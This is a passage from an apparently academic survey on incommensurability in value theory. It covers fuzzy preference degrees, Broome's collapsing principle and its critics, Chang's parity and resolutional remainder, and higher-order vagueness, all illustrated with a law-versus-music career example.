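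He proposes replacing the separate intervals with a set of permissible rankings of all the options together, so that a trip with a bonus is above the same trip without it in every ranking. Gert (2015), in *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement*, accepted that Chang and Rabinowicz had found serious formal problems and offered an improved interval model. By then he regarded the three views as reinforcing one another.

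### Degrees of "at least as good as"

In a semiorder or an interval order, an option either is better than another or is not. As the salary of the legal career rises, law becomes better than music at some exact figure. Fuzzy preference relations make the change gradual. They apply fuzzy set theory, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published in 1965. In that theory, a thing can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. A **fuzzy preference relation** R gives each ordered pair of options a number R(x, y), the degree to which x is at least as good as y. A degree of 1 means x clearly is at least as good, and 0 means it clearly is not.

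For the two careers, let the degree be the share of weights between 0.4 and 0.6 at which one career scores at least as high as the other. Music still scores 4 on income and 8 on fulfilment, while law scores 4 on fulfilment and its income score rises. Law then scores at least as high as music when the weight on income is at least 4 divided by law's income score.

| Law's income | Law at least as good as music | Music at least as good as law |
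|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

The raise from 8 to 8.5 doesn't settle the choice, but it increases the degree of preference from 0.50 to 0.65. This account is attractive because it explains why small improvements matter even though they don't decide the choice.

Transitivity also has to become a matter of degree. A condition that suits these numbers is

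R(x, z) ≥ R(x, y) + R(y, z) − 1.

If x matches y at 80% of the weights and y matches z at 70%, both hold at 50% or more of the weights, and x matches z at all of those. The original careers meet the condition. Law is at least as good as music to degree 0.50, and music is at least as good as improved law to degree 0.35. These degrees sum to less than 1, so the condition allows law to be at least as good as improved law to degree 0, which is the correct degree.

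Many fuzzy theorists use a stronger condition, that R(x, z) is at least the smaller of R(x, y) and R(y, z). Law would then have to be at least as good as improved law to degree 0.35, although it is clearly worse. Under the stronger condition, whenever improved law is clearly better than law, either music is clearly better than law or improved law is clearly better than music. The weaker condition is therefore the better choice for modelling small improvements with degrees.

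### Are the degrees too precise?

A person who can't say whether law is better than music surely can't say that it is at least as good to degree 0.65 rather than 0.64. The figure depends on stipulating that the weights run exactly from 0.4 to 0.6 and that all of them count equally. Using degrees also brings back complete comparability, now between the degrees themselves. Any two numbers can be ranked, so there would always be an answer to whether law is at least as good as music to a greater degree than tea is at least as good as coffee.

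Defenders reply that not every feature of a model represents something, and that the exact numbers don't. A border printed half a millimetre wide on a map doesn't represent a strip of no man's land. On this view it matters that the degree rises with the salary and reaches 1 at some point, but the second decimal place means nothing. This is a fair reply as long as the conclusions don't depend on the exact figures. Another reply is to drop the numbers and let the degrees form a partial order, in which some pairs of degrees are unranked. That avoids false precision, but the theorist must then explain these unranked pairs, when the degrees were meant to explain unranked pairs of options.

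### "Not both are better"

In the most common fuzzy logic, the degree of truth of a compound sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts. The degree of "not p" is 1 minus the degree of p, and the degree of "p and q" is the smaller of the two degrees. When law and music have the income and fulfilment scores we started with, "law is better than music" and "music is better than law" each have degree 0.5. Their conjunction then has degree 0.5, and so does its negation. But the negation should have degree 1, because two things cannot each be better than the other, however rough the comparison is.

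A different rule for "and" fixes this case by adding the two degrees and subtracting 1, or giving 0 if the result is negative. "Both are better" then has degree 0. But so does "law is better and law is better", which should have degree 0.5 because it only repeats a half-true sentence. No rule that uses only the degrees of the parts can give 0.5 for this sentence and 0 for "law is better and music is better", since the parts have degree 0.5 in both. The philosopher Kit Fine made this general point in 1975, using borderline colours.

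Some defenders accept that such contradictions are half true. People do say that a man with thinning hair is and isn't bald, so a contradiction about a borderline case may not be wholly false. This defence is weaker for comparisons. Someone who says that law is and isn't better than music may mean that it is hard to say, but hardly anyone would say that each is better than the other.

Others, including the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, let degrees of truth behave like probabilities. A coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads and a 0.5 probability of landing tails, but no chance of landing both. Likewise, no weight makes law score higher than music and music score higher than law, so "both are better" has degree 0 and "not both are better" has degree 1. The drawback is that the degrees of the parts no longer fix the degree of the whole. One also has to know when the parts are true together,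 which in the two-careers example depends on the weights. If each weight is one admissible way of making "better career" exact, the result is supervaluationism with a number added for the share of precisifications on which a sentence is true.

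## Whether incommensurability is vagueness: Broome's argument of 1997 and its critics

Without the shares, the account is ordinary supervaluationism, in which each weight on income from 0.4 to 0.6 is a precisification of "better career". Law is better at some weights, music is better at others, and the two tie at 0.5, so "law is better", "music is better" and "they are equally good" are all indeterminate. But at each weight one of the three holds, so on this reading it is true that either one career is better or they are equally good, and the ranking has no gap.

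The small-improvement argument then loses two of its premises. As before, improved law has an income of 8.5 instead of 8.

| Weight on income | Premise 1: law is neither better nor worse than music | Premise 2: improved law is better than law | Premise 3: improved law is not better than music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.47 | false | true | true |
| Above 0.47, except 0.5 | false | true | false |
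| Exactly 0.5 | true | true | false |

Premise 2 is true, but premises 1 and 3 are indeterminate. No weight makes both premises 1 and 3 true, as we saw when one weight was correct but unknown, so their conjunction is false. Someone who checks the premises one at a time will not find a false one, which may be why the argument is so persuasive.

In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) concludes that the argument does not establish incomparability, because it cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Gustafsson agrees that indeterminate comparisons would defeat the argument, but denies that their mere possibility does, because any premise of any argument might turn out indeterminate. A critic therefore has to give some reason to think that "better" is vague in these cases.

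### A chain and a fixed standard

John Broome's *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997) gives an argument that, if it succeeds, leaves vagueness as the only option. Broome compares one fixed thing, the standard, with a chain of things that get steadily better. Stonehenge is less impressive than St Peter's and more impressive than a gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey. If we imagine a continuous series of churches from the chapel to St Peter's, there may be a zone in the middle where the comparison with Stonehenge has no determinate answer. In the two-careers example, music can be the standard, and the chain can be a legal career whose income rises smoothly from 0 to beyond 10.

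Broome distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy that might occur in the middle zone. In **hard indeterminacy**, there is more than one income at which it is false that law is better than music and false that music is better than law. Law cannot tie with music anywhere in such a zone, because any change in income would break the tie, leaving a zone of only one income. So a hard zone contains incommensurable pairs, as defined earlier. In **soft indeterminacy**, it is neither true nor false that law is better, and neither true nor false that music is. Broome argues that only soft indeterminacy exists, so the pairs that look incommensurable are borderline cases of "better".

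Broome's main premise is the **collapsing principle**: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He intends the principle to hold for every comparative, including "redder" and "more impressive".

Suppose there is a hard zone from an income of 7 to an income of 10, and its upper edge is vague. At 10.1, say, it is neither true nor false that law is better than music.

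1. At 10, it is false that music is better than law, because 10 is in the hard zone.
2. Law at 10.1 is better than law at 10, so it is also false that music is better than law at 10.1.
3. By supposition, it is not false that law at 10.1 is better than music.
4. By the collapsing principle, law at 10.1 is better than music, which contradicts the supposition.

The same reasoning applies at the lower edge. A hard zone must therefore have perfectly sharp edges, and one more dollar would turn a legal career that is definitely not better than music into one that definitely is. Broome finds this hard to believe of a word like "better", so he gives up the hard zone. (His own view raises a similar question, whether the soft zone begins at a sharp point.)

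The principle also restricts soft indeterminacy. Wherever it is vague whether law is better than music, it must also be vague whether music is better than law. The two-careers example meets this condition, since both claims are indeterminate at incomes from about 6.7 to 10.

Broome defends the principle by arguing that the slightest asymmetry is enough to make one thing exceed another, just as one object is heavier if the scales tip even slightly towards it. He supports this with a story about Canberra, where each new suburb is named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. If you find it false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, it would be quite wrong to name the suburb after Wye. Broome argues that the decision could not be so obvious unless Exe was the greater Australian.

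Broome's story supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. No way of making "greater" exact makes Wye the greater, and some ways make Exe the greater. That is reason enough to choose Exe, even if it is not definitely true that Exe is greater.

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang objects to the chain instead, denying that we can always arrange versions of a career so that each is slightly better than the last. A small change may bring in an aspect of goodness that was previously irrelevant, or it may improve a part and spoil the whole. These objections limit how many pairs Broome's argument covers, but the argument still applies where a chain exists, as one seems to with a rising salary. Chang also relies on such chains in her arguments for parity. In those cases, she has to reject the collapsing principle if she wants the edges to be vague.

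### Alarm clocks, cavaliers and large countries

Erik Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also rejects the collapsing principle. In one of his examples, two alarm clocks are identical except that one is waterproof. Alarm clocks rarely get wet, so it may be indeterminate whether the waterproof one is better. The ordinary clock is definitely not better, since being waterproof does no harm. The collapsing principle then implies that the waterproof clock is definitely better, which contradicts the assumption that this is indeterminate.

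Broome replied in 2009 that he sees no reason to think it can be indeterminate whether a feature counts, and that Carlson's example assumes this kind of indeterminacy without showing that it exists. This reply is awkward for Broome because he explains hard cases by vague weights. If the weight on income can be indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.6, it is unclear why the weight on being waterproof cannot be indeterminate between 0 and 0.1. At a weight of 0 the clocks tie, and at any higher weight the waterproof one is better, which is Carlson's case.

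Gustafsson's counterexample does not depend on whether a feature counts. Art and Bart are two cavaliers who are alike except that Art is definitely bald and Bart is a borderline case. The example assumes that being bald definitely makes someone a worse cavalier but that how bald he is doesn't matter, so Bart isn't better just because he is less bald than Art. It is then false that Art is the better cavalier, and indeterminate whether Bart is.

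Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014) derives a contradiction from that principle. Elson calls one set of men "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A contains ten tall men, set B contains ten tall men and one borderline tall man, and set C contains eleven tall men.

- It is false that A is settaller than B, but not false that B is settaller than A. By the collapsing principle, B is settaller than A, so the eleventh man in B must be tall.
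- It is false that B is settaller than C, but not false that C is settaller than B. By the collapsing principle, C is settaller than B, so the eleventh man in B must not be tall.

The derivation assumes only that there is a borderline tall man. Elson concludes that the principle is false if there are borderline cases and has nothing to apply to if there are none.

In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018), Gustafsson denies that the principle rules out borderline cases, though he thinks it implausible. He says it covers only genuine comparatives, which hold when one thing has a higher degree of some property than another. Chang had proposed "much heavier than" as a counterexample to the principle, since one thing can be a borderline case of being much heavier than another. Gustafsson replies that this phrase is not a comparative, because we can say that Smith is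 somewhat heavier than Jones but not that he is somewhat much heavier.

Elson also has an example in which the relation is "better as a holiday destination", which is certainly a comparative. He prefers large countries to ones that are not large, but size makes no further difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Suppose the three are otherwise equally good. The collapsing principle implies that France is better than Ireland, which can be true only if France is large, and that China is better than France, which can be true only if France is not large.

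In his 2022 chapter *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts that this counterexample is sound, though he calls the property highly contrived and knows of no natural one that behaves the same way. He also points out that it does not provide a case of hard indeterminacy, because any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is the same size as France, and so ties with it.

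### Repairing the principle

One way to save Broome's argument is to restrict the principle. In 2012 Cristian Constantinescu proposed applying it only where it is determinate which features count. This excludes the alarm clocks but not the cavaliers or the large countries. In *Vague Comparisons* (2016), he offers a broader restriction. He calls a comparison genuinely vague only if it stays vague after we make the plain adjective and the names of the things compared exact. Suppose Cee scores 97 on a numerical test and 52 on a verbal test, while Dee scores 75 on both. We could stipulate that a person is intelligent if she scores at least 51 on each. Both women are then intelligent, but it is still unclear which is more intelligent. In the other examples, he argues, the vagueness comes entirely from the plain adjective. If we make "bald" exact, it is no longer indeterminate which cavalier is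 better, and the same goes for "tall" and the sets of men.

The restriction has a rationale, since it separates comparisons that are vague because respects are hard to weigh from comparisons whose vagueness has another source. But it may not exclude Carlson's cases. Two alarm clocks can both be definitely good whether or not being waterproof counts. A sharp line between good and not-good alarm clocks would then not settle which clock is better, just as a sharp line for "intelligent" does not rank Cee and Dee. To remove the indeterminacy, we would also have to stipulate which features count.

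In *A more plausible collapsing principle*, Herlitz and Andersson (2018) weaken the principle's conclusion instead of narrowing its scope. On their version, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is at least as good as y. This fits all the examples, since the waterproof clock is definitely at least as good as the ordinary one, Bart is definitely at least as good a cavalier as Art, and France is definitely at least as good a destination as Ireland.

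The weaker principle still rules out a hard zone with vague edges. In the earlier proof, it implies that law at 10.1 is better than music or ties with it. If they tied, law at 10 would be worse than music, but it isn't, because 10 lies in the hard zone. So law at 10.1 is better, and its comparison with music is not vague.

Herlitz and Andersson hold that their weaker version of the principle is at least as intuitive as the original. Broome does not adopt it, even though it would help his argument. He finds nothing independently attractive in it and sees no reason to keep it once the stronger principle has failed.

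Someone who believes in hard zones can reject both versions of the collapsing principle without contradiction. Suppose that one career is better than another only if it scores higher at every reasonable weight, and that it is vague whether the reasonable weights run from 0.4 to 0.6 or only from 0.41 to 0.59. At an income of 8, law and music are incommensurable on either range. At 9.9, law is better than music on the narrower range but incommensurable with it on the wider one. So it is indeterminate whether law at 9.9 is better, false that music is better, and false that they tie. Both versions therefore fail at the vague edge of the hard zone. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, likewise adds vagueness to a formal model that allows several kinds of incommensurability. The collapsing principles are therefore substantive claims about value, not part of the logic of vagueness.

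Broome relies less on the principle in his 2022 chapter. He still finds it attractive and thinks it may be true in common cases, but he puts more weight on the idea that hard comparisons come in grades. A legal career with an income of 9 seems closer to being better than music than one with an income of 8, even if neither is definitely better. Vague weights explain this in much the same way as the fuzzy degrees did, because at a higher income law is better than music on more of the weights. If the zone is hard, it is false at both incomes that law is better, so the raise seems to bring law no closer to being better.

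Broome rightly calls this evidence inconclusive, since someone who believes in hard zones can produce the same grades by counting the reasonable weights that favour law. The last argument in his chapter concerns a person who can end up worse off through a series of choices between such options. He thinks vagueness best explains what goes wrong, and that the explanation requires betterness to have grades.

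### The vagueness view without the principle

Carlson's and Elson's counterexamples refute an argument for the vagueness view, not the view itself, which Elson accepts. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), he argues that critics were wrong to treat the view as dependent on the collapsing principle. He places the burden of proof on anyone who believes in a phenomenon beyond vagueness, because evaluative words are vague in any case and their vagueness produces pairs that look incommensurable.

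Elson links evaluative words to ordinary ones to show that evaluative words are vague. Suppose Pauper, Merchant and King each give £5 a month to charity and that, other things being equal, a person who gives £5 is stingy if and only if she is rich. King is clearly both rich and stingy, and Pauper is clearly neither. Merchant is borderline rich, so she must be borderline stingy, because a definite verdict on whether she is stingy would imply a definite verdict on whether she is rich. Elson also asks whether it is more cowardly to run from one man with a shotgun or from a dozen men with only their fists.

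A comparison can be vague because the exchange rate between respects is vague, as in the two-careers example, or because it depends on a vague plain adjective or noun. Suppose that military strength depends only on the number of men of military age, and that men of 57 are borderline cases. One country has 20,000 more men of 57 than another, which has 10,000 more men of 50. It is then indeterminate which country is stronger, although strength has only one dimension. Raz listed vagueness and the incomplete definition of how much each criterion contributes as separate sources of incomparability. Elson replies that a vague exchange rate is such an incomplete definition, so Raz has described one source twice.

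A vague exchange rate also explains why some pairs with mixed advantages are easy to compare and why exact ties are rare. An option far ahead in one respect and barely behind in the other can be better at every admissible rate. Law and music can tie at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 only if they have equal income scores and equal fulfilment scores.

These explanations are good, but they work equally well if the careers are incommensurable and a range of weights is reasonable. Elson's argument therefore rests on economy, and he does not claim to rule out a mixture of vagueness and incommensurability. He also has to accept some awkward consequences. Without the collapsing principle, the alarm clocks count as a hard case in the same sense as law and music, even though the ordinary clock is definitely not better. Elson replies that it is also puzzling whether one may choose the ordinary clock.

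Part of his case for economy is that, as far as he knows, nobody believes in incommensurable pairs outside evaluative comparisons. Chang at least raises the possibility, suggesting that a bicycle and a wall stud may be on a par in bulkiness. She also denies that an unclear exchange rate is a sign of vagueness. Theories of justice disagree about how much each component of justice counts, and she regards them as competing substantive theories, not as ways of making one vague word exact. The vagueness theorist could accept this for most disputes about justice and still hold that several weights remain admissible once the arguments are over.

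### What stipulation leaves open

Chang's main objection to the vagueness view is that we can settle borderline cases of a vague term by fiat, but not hard comparisons. In a thought experiment from 2002, Jack and Jill play a game in which they must sort people into a "bald" pile and a "not bald" pile. Herbert is borderline bald, and Jack puts him in one pile and Jill in the other. They know all the facts about his hair, and Chang thinks they don't really disagree, since each made an arbitrary choice that could have been made by flipping a coin. The players must then say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. If Jack chooses Mozart and Jill chooses Michelangelo, Chang thinks they really do disagree, and that each can give arguments.

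In her chapter in the 2022 volume that also contains Broome's, Chang argues that hard cases are not cases of vagueness, because stipulating an answer to a hard case leaves something unresolved, which she calls "resolutional remainder". Stipulating that a borderline bald man counts as bald settles whether to call him bald, but stipulating that investment banking is a better career than interior design leaves the question of how the two compare as open as it was. She intends the argument to apply whether the vagueness is in our words or in the world.

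Elson objects that if Jack and Jill know all the facts and agree that neither Mozart nor the painter was more creative, they cannot also have arguments from creativity for putting Mozart in the "more creative" pile. Any such argument would be an argument that he was more creative. Elson attributes the apparent difference between this case and borderline baldness to the choice of examples. "Bald" describes one person and depends mainly on hair, while "more creative" compares two people, is evaluative and depends on many things.

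Elson therefore constructs a closer pair of cases. Two admissions officers have one place left and two candidates, one with test scores about 5% higher and the other with somewhat more volunteering. In one version, the officers must admit the better candidate. In the other, they must admit whoever has the higher scores, unless that candidate has done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering, and the difference in hours is a borderline case of "substantially fewer". Elson finds no difference between the two versions. In both, once the officers agree that their instructions don't determine an answer, they have to choose arbitrarily.

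This shows that the officers may have to act in the same way in both versions, but Chang's claim is about whether acting settles the question. An officer who tosses a coin fills the place, but she does not thereby find out, or make it true, that the candidate she admitted was better. Elson can reply that, in the other version, the toss does not make the difference in hours substantial either.

Other defenders of vagueness attribute the open question to our attitudes. Constantinescu suggests that stipulation feels less arbitrary where the outcome matters to us, and Robert Williams suggests that we are uneasy because equally competent people might stipulate differently. Chang replies that the question remains open regardless of our feelings or the stakes. A primary school teacher who stipulates that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's has not settled how the paintings compare,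 even if nobody cares.

A better answer for the vagueness theorist is that stipulation never settles a question in its original sense. After Jack's decision, Herbert is still borderline bald in the ordinary sense, as Chang grants. Jack has settled only how to use the word from then on. We are content with that because nothing important depends on the ordinary sense of "bald", but we are less content when we use the ordinary concept to decide what to do. For example, setting the age of majority at 18 settles who may sign a contract, but not whether a particular girl of 17 is mature enough to live alone. That question remains after the stipulation even though "mature" is surely vague, and the same may be true of questions about which career is better.

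Chang anticipates something like this and replies that if stipulation cannot settle the vagueness in evaluative cases, it is unclear how vagueness helps explain them. But vagueness still explains why these cases have no definite answer, which is what the vagueness theorist wanted to explain.

Her own explanation is that the careers are on a par, so nobody can make one better by declaring that it is. Even if the argument succeeds against vagueness, it does not favour parity over incomparability. If banking and design were incomparable, it would also be false that either was better, and stipulation would not change that.

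## Whether the range of admissible precisifications has sharp edges

Broome rejects the hard zone because it would have perfectly sharp edges, but the soft zone he accepts seems to have them too. Suppose the weights on income from 0.4 to 0.6 are admissible and 0.399 is not. At a weight of *w*, law's lead over music is its income times *w*, minus 4. The edge therefore lies, as before, at an income of 10, a rise of 2 points. If a point of income stands for $10,000 a year, after a raise of $20,000 it is still indeterminate whether law is better, and one more dollar makes it determinately better.

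If 0.399 were the lowest admissible weight, the raise would have to exceed about $20,250. Nothing in the way people talk about good careers seems to favour one figure over the other. Vagueness theorists object to a single correct weight for the same reason, since nothing seems to make it 0.5 rather than 0.501. But a range has two ends, so their view appears to need two arbitrary numbers instead of one.

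Comparisons that have nothing to do with value raise the same difficulty. Constantinescu imagines photographing Winston Churchill each time he loses a hair and comparing each photograph with a single picture of Gandhi, whose hair is short and thin. Gandhi is clearly balder than Churchill in the first photograph and clearly not balder than the hairless Churchill in the last. No single hair seems to mark the change from one to the other, or the boundary between the photographs in which Gandhi is determinately balder and those in which it is indeterminate whether he is.

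People who represent a person's uncertainty by a set of probabilities instead of a single one face a parallel problem. Rinard's *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* (2017) asks for the exact upper end of your range of confidence that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow, and any answer, such as 0.0001 or 0.00009, seems arbitrary.

### Determinately determinately better

Philosophers state the problem more exactly with the operator "determinately", which attaches to whole sentences. "Determinately p" holds on a precisification if and only if p holds on every admissible precisification. At an income of 12, law is determinately better than music. At 9, law is neither determinately better nor determinately not better, so the case is borderline.

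The operator "determinately" can apply to a sentence that already contains it. If it is vague whether a weight of 0.399 is admissible, then it is vague whether law is determinately better at an income of 10.02, because law is ahead at 0.4 and behind at 0.399. Law may then be determinately better without being determinately determinately better. **Higher-order vagueness** is vagueness in the line between a word's clear cases and its borderline cases, or in any further line of this kind.

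Most vague words seem to have higher-order vagueness. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine supposes that James has a few fewer hairs than Herbert, who is borderline bald, and suggests that James may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Introducing a term for the cases between F and G does not help, as Wright (2010) explains in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, because the new term's borders with F and with G seem to be vague too. Wright considers the endless hierarchy that appears to follow an illusion.

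Fine makes the hierarchy precise by using sequences of choices. A sequence might start with an admissible weight of 0.5, followed by an admissible range that contains this weight, such as 0.4 to 0.6. Next comes an admissible set of ranges that contains this one, perhaps along with 0.39 to 0.61 and 0.41 to 0.59, and so on upwards. At each level, other choices would have been equally good. Each sequence settles which sequences count as admissible, and "determinately p" holds on a sequence if p holds on all of those. What is admissible, and so what is determinately the case, therefore varies from one sequence to another. In the resulting logic, whatever is determinately so is so, but it need not be determinately determinately so.

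Fine saw that this hierarchy does not remove the sharp edge. We can ask whether law is ahead at every weight that appears anywhere in the hierarchy. If the lowest of these weights is 0.39, law passes this strictest test when its income exceeds about 10.26, and every law career just below that figure counts as a clear borderline case, however slight the doubt about it. Rinard makes the same objection to infinite hierarchies. Some heights are tall and not borderline at any level, and a sharp line would have to separate these heights from all others.

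The only alternative Fine could see was that the set of admissible specifications is itself intrinsically vague. What our words mean would then be a vague fact. He called this a puzzle that is difficult to answer convincingly, and remarked that our intuitions seem to run out after the second or third order of vagueness.

### Fara's argument

In *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness*, Delia Graff Fara (2003) turned the puzzle into a proof that two of the supervaluationist's commitments conflict with each other. Cobreros (2011) sets out the proof in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*.

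Suppose each legal career in a series pays a dollar less than the one before. The first is clearly better than a career in music and the last clearly is not, but we can find no dollar at which law stops being better. Supervaluationists explain this by saying that borderline cases lie in between, so no career that is determinately better comes immediately before one that is determinately not better. Fara calls this claim a **gap principle**.

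We are just as unable to find the last career that is determinately better, and the same kind of explanation seems to be called for. No career that is determinately determinately better comes immediately before one that is determinately not determinately better. The reasoning repeats at every order. Write B(*x*) for "career *x* is better than music", D for "determinately" and Dⁿ for *n* uses of it in a row. The gap principles are then all the sentences of this form:

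If DDⁿB(*x*), then not D(not DⁿB(*x* + 1)).

The other commitment is D-introduction, the rule that one may infer "determinately p" from p. For supervaluationists, "determinately p" amounts to "it is true that p", and Fara argues that p could hardly be true if "it is true that p" were not. Supervaluationists reject the stronger conditional "if p, then determinately p", because a borderline p holds on some precisifications and "determinately p" holds on none. D-introduction requires only that if p holds on all precisifications, so does "determinately p".

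Now suppose that there are just four careers, that career 1 is better than music and that career 4 is not.

1. Career 4 is not better, so by D-introduction it is determinately not better. By a gap principle, career 3 is not determinately better.
2. By D-introduction, it is determinate that career 3 is not determinately better. By the gap principle of the next order, career 2 is not determinately determinately better.
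3. By D-introduction, this is determinate too. By the gap principle of the order after that, DDDB(1) is false.
4. But career 1 is better, and three uses of D-introduction give DDDB(1), which is a contradiction.

Nobody would believe the gap principles for a series of only four careers, but the proof works for a series of any finite length. If the income falls from $120,000 to $60,000 a dollar at a time, there are 60,001 careers, and deriving the contradiction takes 60,000 gap principles. Fara imagines someone holding the first item of the series in her left hand and the last in her right. Each gap principle makes her move her right hand at least one place to the left. She has to do this 60,000 times, but there are only 59,999 careers between her hands at the start.

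The contradiction needs as many gap principles as there are steps in the series, so we could avoid it by accepting the principles only for the first few orders, on the grounds that nobody understands "determinately" repeated 60,000 times. But this would not explain why we cannot find an edge at the next order, and Cobreros sees no reason for the hierarchy to stop at any particular level.

### Keeping the theory vague and weakening the logic

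Supervaluationists can say that their own theory uses vague words. Mahtani (2019), in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, follows Rosanna Keefe in holding that "admissible precisification" is vague. "The weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are admissible" is then a rough statement, like "men with fewer than 5,000 hairs are bald". A theory of the vagueness of "admissible" would use vague words too, and so on without end. Mahtani does not find this troubling, because the first theory is correct as it stands and we need the second only to explain the vagueness in the first.

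She thinks people who use sets of probabilities cannot say the same. They rejected a single probability because it was too precise. A set with exact ends is also too precise, so by their own reasoning they should replace it with a set of sets, then replace that, and so on.

Someone who thinks that careers in law and music are incommensurable, because a range of weights is reasonable, may also call the ends of that range vague. She then needs incommensurability to explain the middle of the range and vagueness to explain its ends. Someone who thinks that "better career" is merely vague can explain both by vagueness, which is a point in favour of the vagueness view.

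Calling the theory vague does not answer Fara, because her contradiction arises among sentences that contain "determinately", whatever language we use to discuss them. A supervaluationist still has to give something up, and Cobreros gives up D-introduction. He observes that "holds on every precisification" is a precise notion, which any sentence either satisfies or does not, so it leaves no room even for second-order vagueness. He therefore makes truth relative, so that a sentence is true at a given precisification if it holds on every precisification admissible from there.

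Suppose, for example, that the weights admissible from any given weight are those within 0.1 of it. From 0.5 these run from 0.4 to 0.6, and from 0.4 they run from 0.3 to 0.5. At an income of 10.5, law is ahead at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so "law is better" is true at 0.5. But "law is determinately better" does not hold at 0.4, because law is behind at 0.35. Since 0.4 is admissible from 0.5, "law is determinately better" is not true at 0.5. The step from p to "determinately p" therefore fails, and Fara's proof relies on that step at every stage. Cobreros also constructs a model of a four-member series in which the gap principles hold even though the first and last members are clear cases at every order.

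It sounds odd that law could be better without it being true that law is determinately better. Cobreros replies that the oddity comes from the same intuition as "if he is bald, he is determinately bald", which supervaluationists reject anyway. On his account, too, nobody can truly assert "law is better, but not determinately better". The weaker logic also fits experience, since we can often tell that a series contains borderline cases without being able to point to a clear one. *Vagueness at every order* instead drops B, the principle that anything that is so is determinately not determinately false, and also describes models with vagueness at every order.

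These models show that a supervaluationist can consistently hold the gap principles. But they still use exact numbers, and a margin of 0.1 around each weight is as arbitrary as a range from 0.4 to 0.6.

### No boundaries, or hidden ones

Mark Sainsbury rejected the assumption behind the whole dispute that a vague word sorts things into sets. In legal theory, Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, reached a similar view. He argues that we should not even call the location of a vague word's boundary indeterminate, because the idea of a location is misleading. A vague word applies to things that are sufficiently similar to its paradigms, and no theory can specify more precisely how similar they must be. On this view, we can drop the gap principles, at least as an explanation, because the better careers and the others do not form two sets that a band of borderline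 cases must separate.

Rinard argues that to avoid every sharp line, we must deny that each case either is or is not as clear as a case can be. We can't divide the cases into those we can classify and those we can't, since that would bring back a sharp line. The position therefore requires a non-classical logic, in which "p or not p" can fail. This is a serious drawback for theorists of value, because the vagueness view appealed to many of them by keeping it true that one of two careers is better or they are equally good.

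Epistemicists keep classical logic and accept that the range has sharp edges. Fara notes that one can read "definitely" as "it is known that" or "it is knowable that". D-introduction then fails because something can be true without anyone being able to know it, and the gap principles become claims about the limits of knowledge. This resolves the contradiction, but it weakens the case for having a range at all, because anyone who can believe in an unknowable lowest weight of exactly 0.4 has little reason to reject an unknowable correct weight of exactly 0.5.

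### Writing the set down

Anyone who writes down a set of value functions must give it exact ends, whichever theory of vagueness she accepts. An epistemicist would take the range to represent her uncertainty about one correct weight, which she could describe more fully by giving the weights probabilities. If "admissible" is vague, the range is one acceptable way of making it exact, and she should check whether her verdicts change when the lower end moves slightly, say to 0.39 or 0.41. If there are no boundaries, no range is the right one, and she can only describe some clear cases.

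She might also treat the endpoints of the range as an artefact of the model, as defenders of fuzzy degrees treat the second decimal place. Rinard offers a justification for this. On her view, a written range of probabilities is a partial description that commits the writer only to claims about the numbers outside it, so many ranges can be accurate at once, some more informative than others.

Applied to weights, this means giving a range such as 0.35 to 0.65 and claiming only that weights outside it are clearly inadmissible. An option that is better at every weight in the range is then determinately better, as law is at incomes above about 11.43. The writer can add an inner range of clearly admissible weights, say 0.45 to 0.55. Where weights in the inner range give different rankings, at incomes between about 7.27 and 8.89, the comparison is clearly indeterminate. Between 8.89 and 11.43 the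 writer makes no claim. On Rinard's view there is no best outer range, because the end of the narrowest accurate range would be a sharp edge.

A sharp edge affects decisions once somebody acts on it, even if it is an artefact. If a careers service recommends law only when it is better at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, one dollar of income at the edge changes its advice. The harm near the edge is limited. If the range should have started at 0.39, the service would wrongly recommend law at incomes between 10 and about 10.26, where law trails music by less than 0.1 of a point at that weight. The error grows with the distance between the options, because the same change in weight alters the gap between their totals more when one is far ahead on income and the other far ahead on fulfilment.

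## Chang's case for parity and the chaining argument, from 2002

In 2002 Chang observed that all three of the usual explanations of hard cases, such as the choice between law and music, rest on the trichotomy thesis. On this thesis, if two things are comparable, the first is better than, worse than or as good as the second. People who blame our ignorance think the careers are comparable, so they conclude that one of these three relations holds. People who believe in incomparability think none of the three holds, so they conclude that the careers are incomparable. Vagueness theorists assume that the only unsettled matter is which of the three holds. Chang thinks the thesis is appealing partly because we tend to treat goodness like length, and one thing must be longer than another, shorter or the same length.

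Chang argues against the thesis by elimination. First she uses the small-improvement argument to show that, for some pairs of things, none of the three relations holds. Then she uses what she calls the chaining argument to show that some of these pairs are still comparable. If both arguments succeed, a fourth relation, which she calls parity, holds between the things in those pairs. Last, she argues that such pairs are not borderline cases of "better".

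Besides the argument from stipulation, Chang appeals to our intuitions about the cases. Someone who is somewhat inclined to call Herbert bald is also somewhat inclined to deny it. But a committee that has carefully compared two philosophers' work may be inclined to judge that neither is more talented, and not at all inclined to judge that one is. This contrast is less clear than she needs, because people also say that men like Herbert are neither bald nor not bald.

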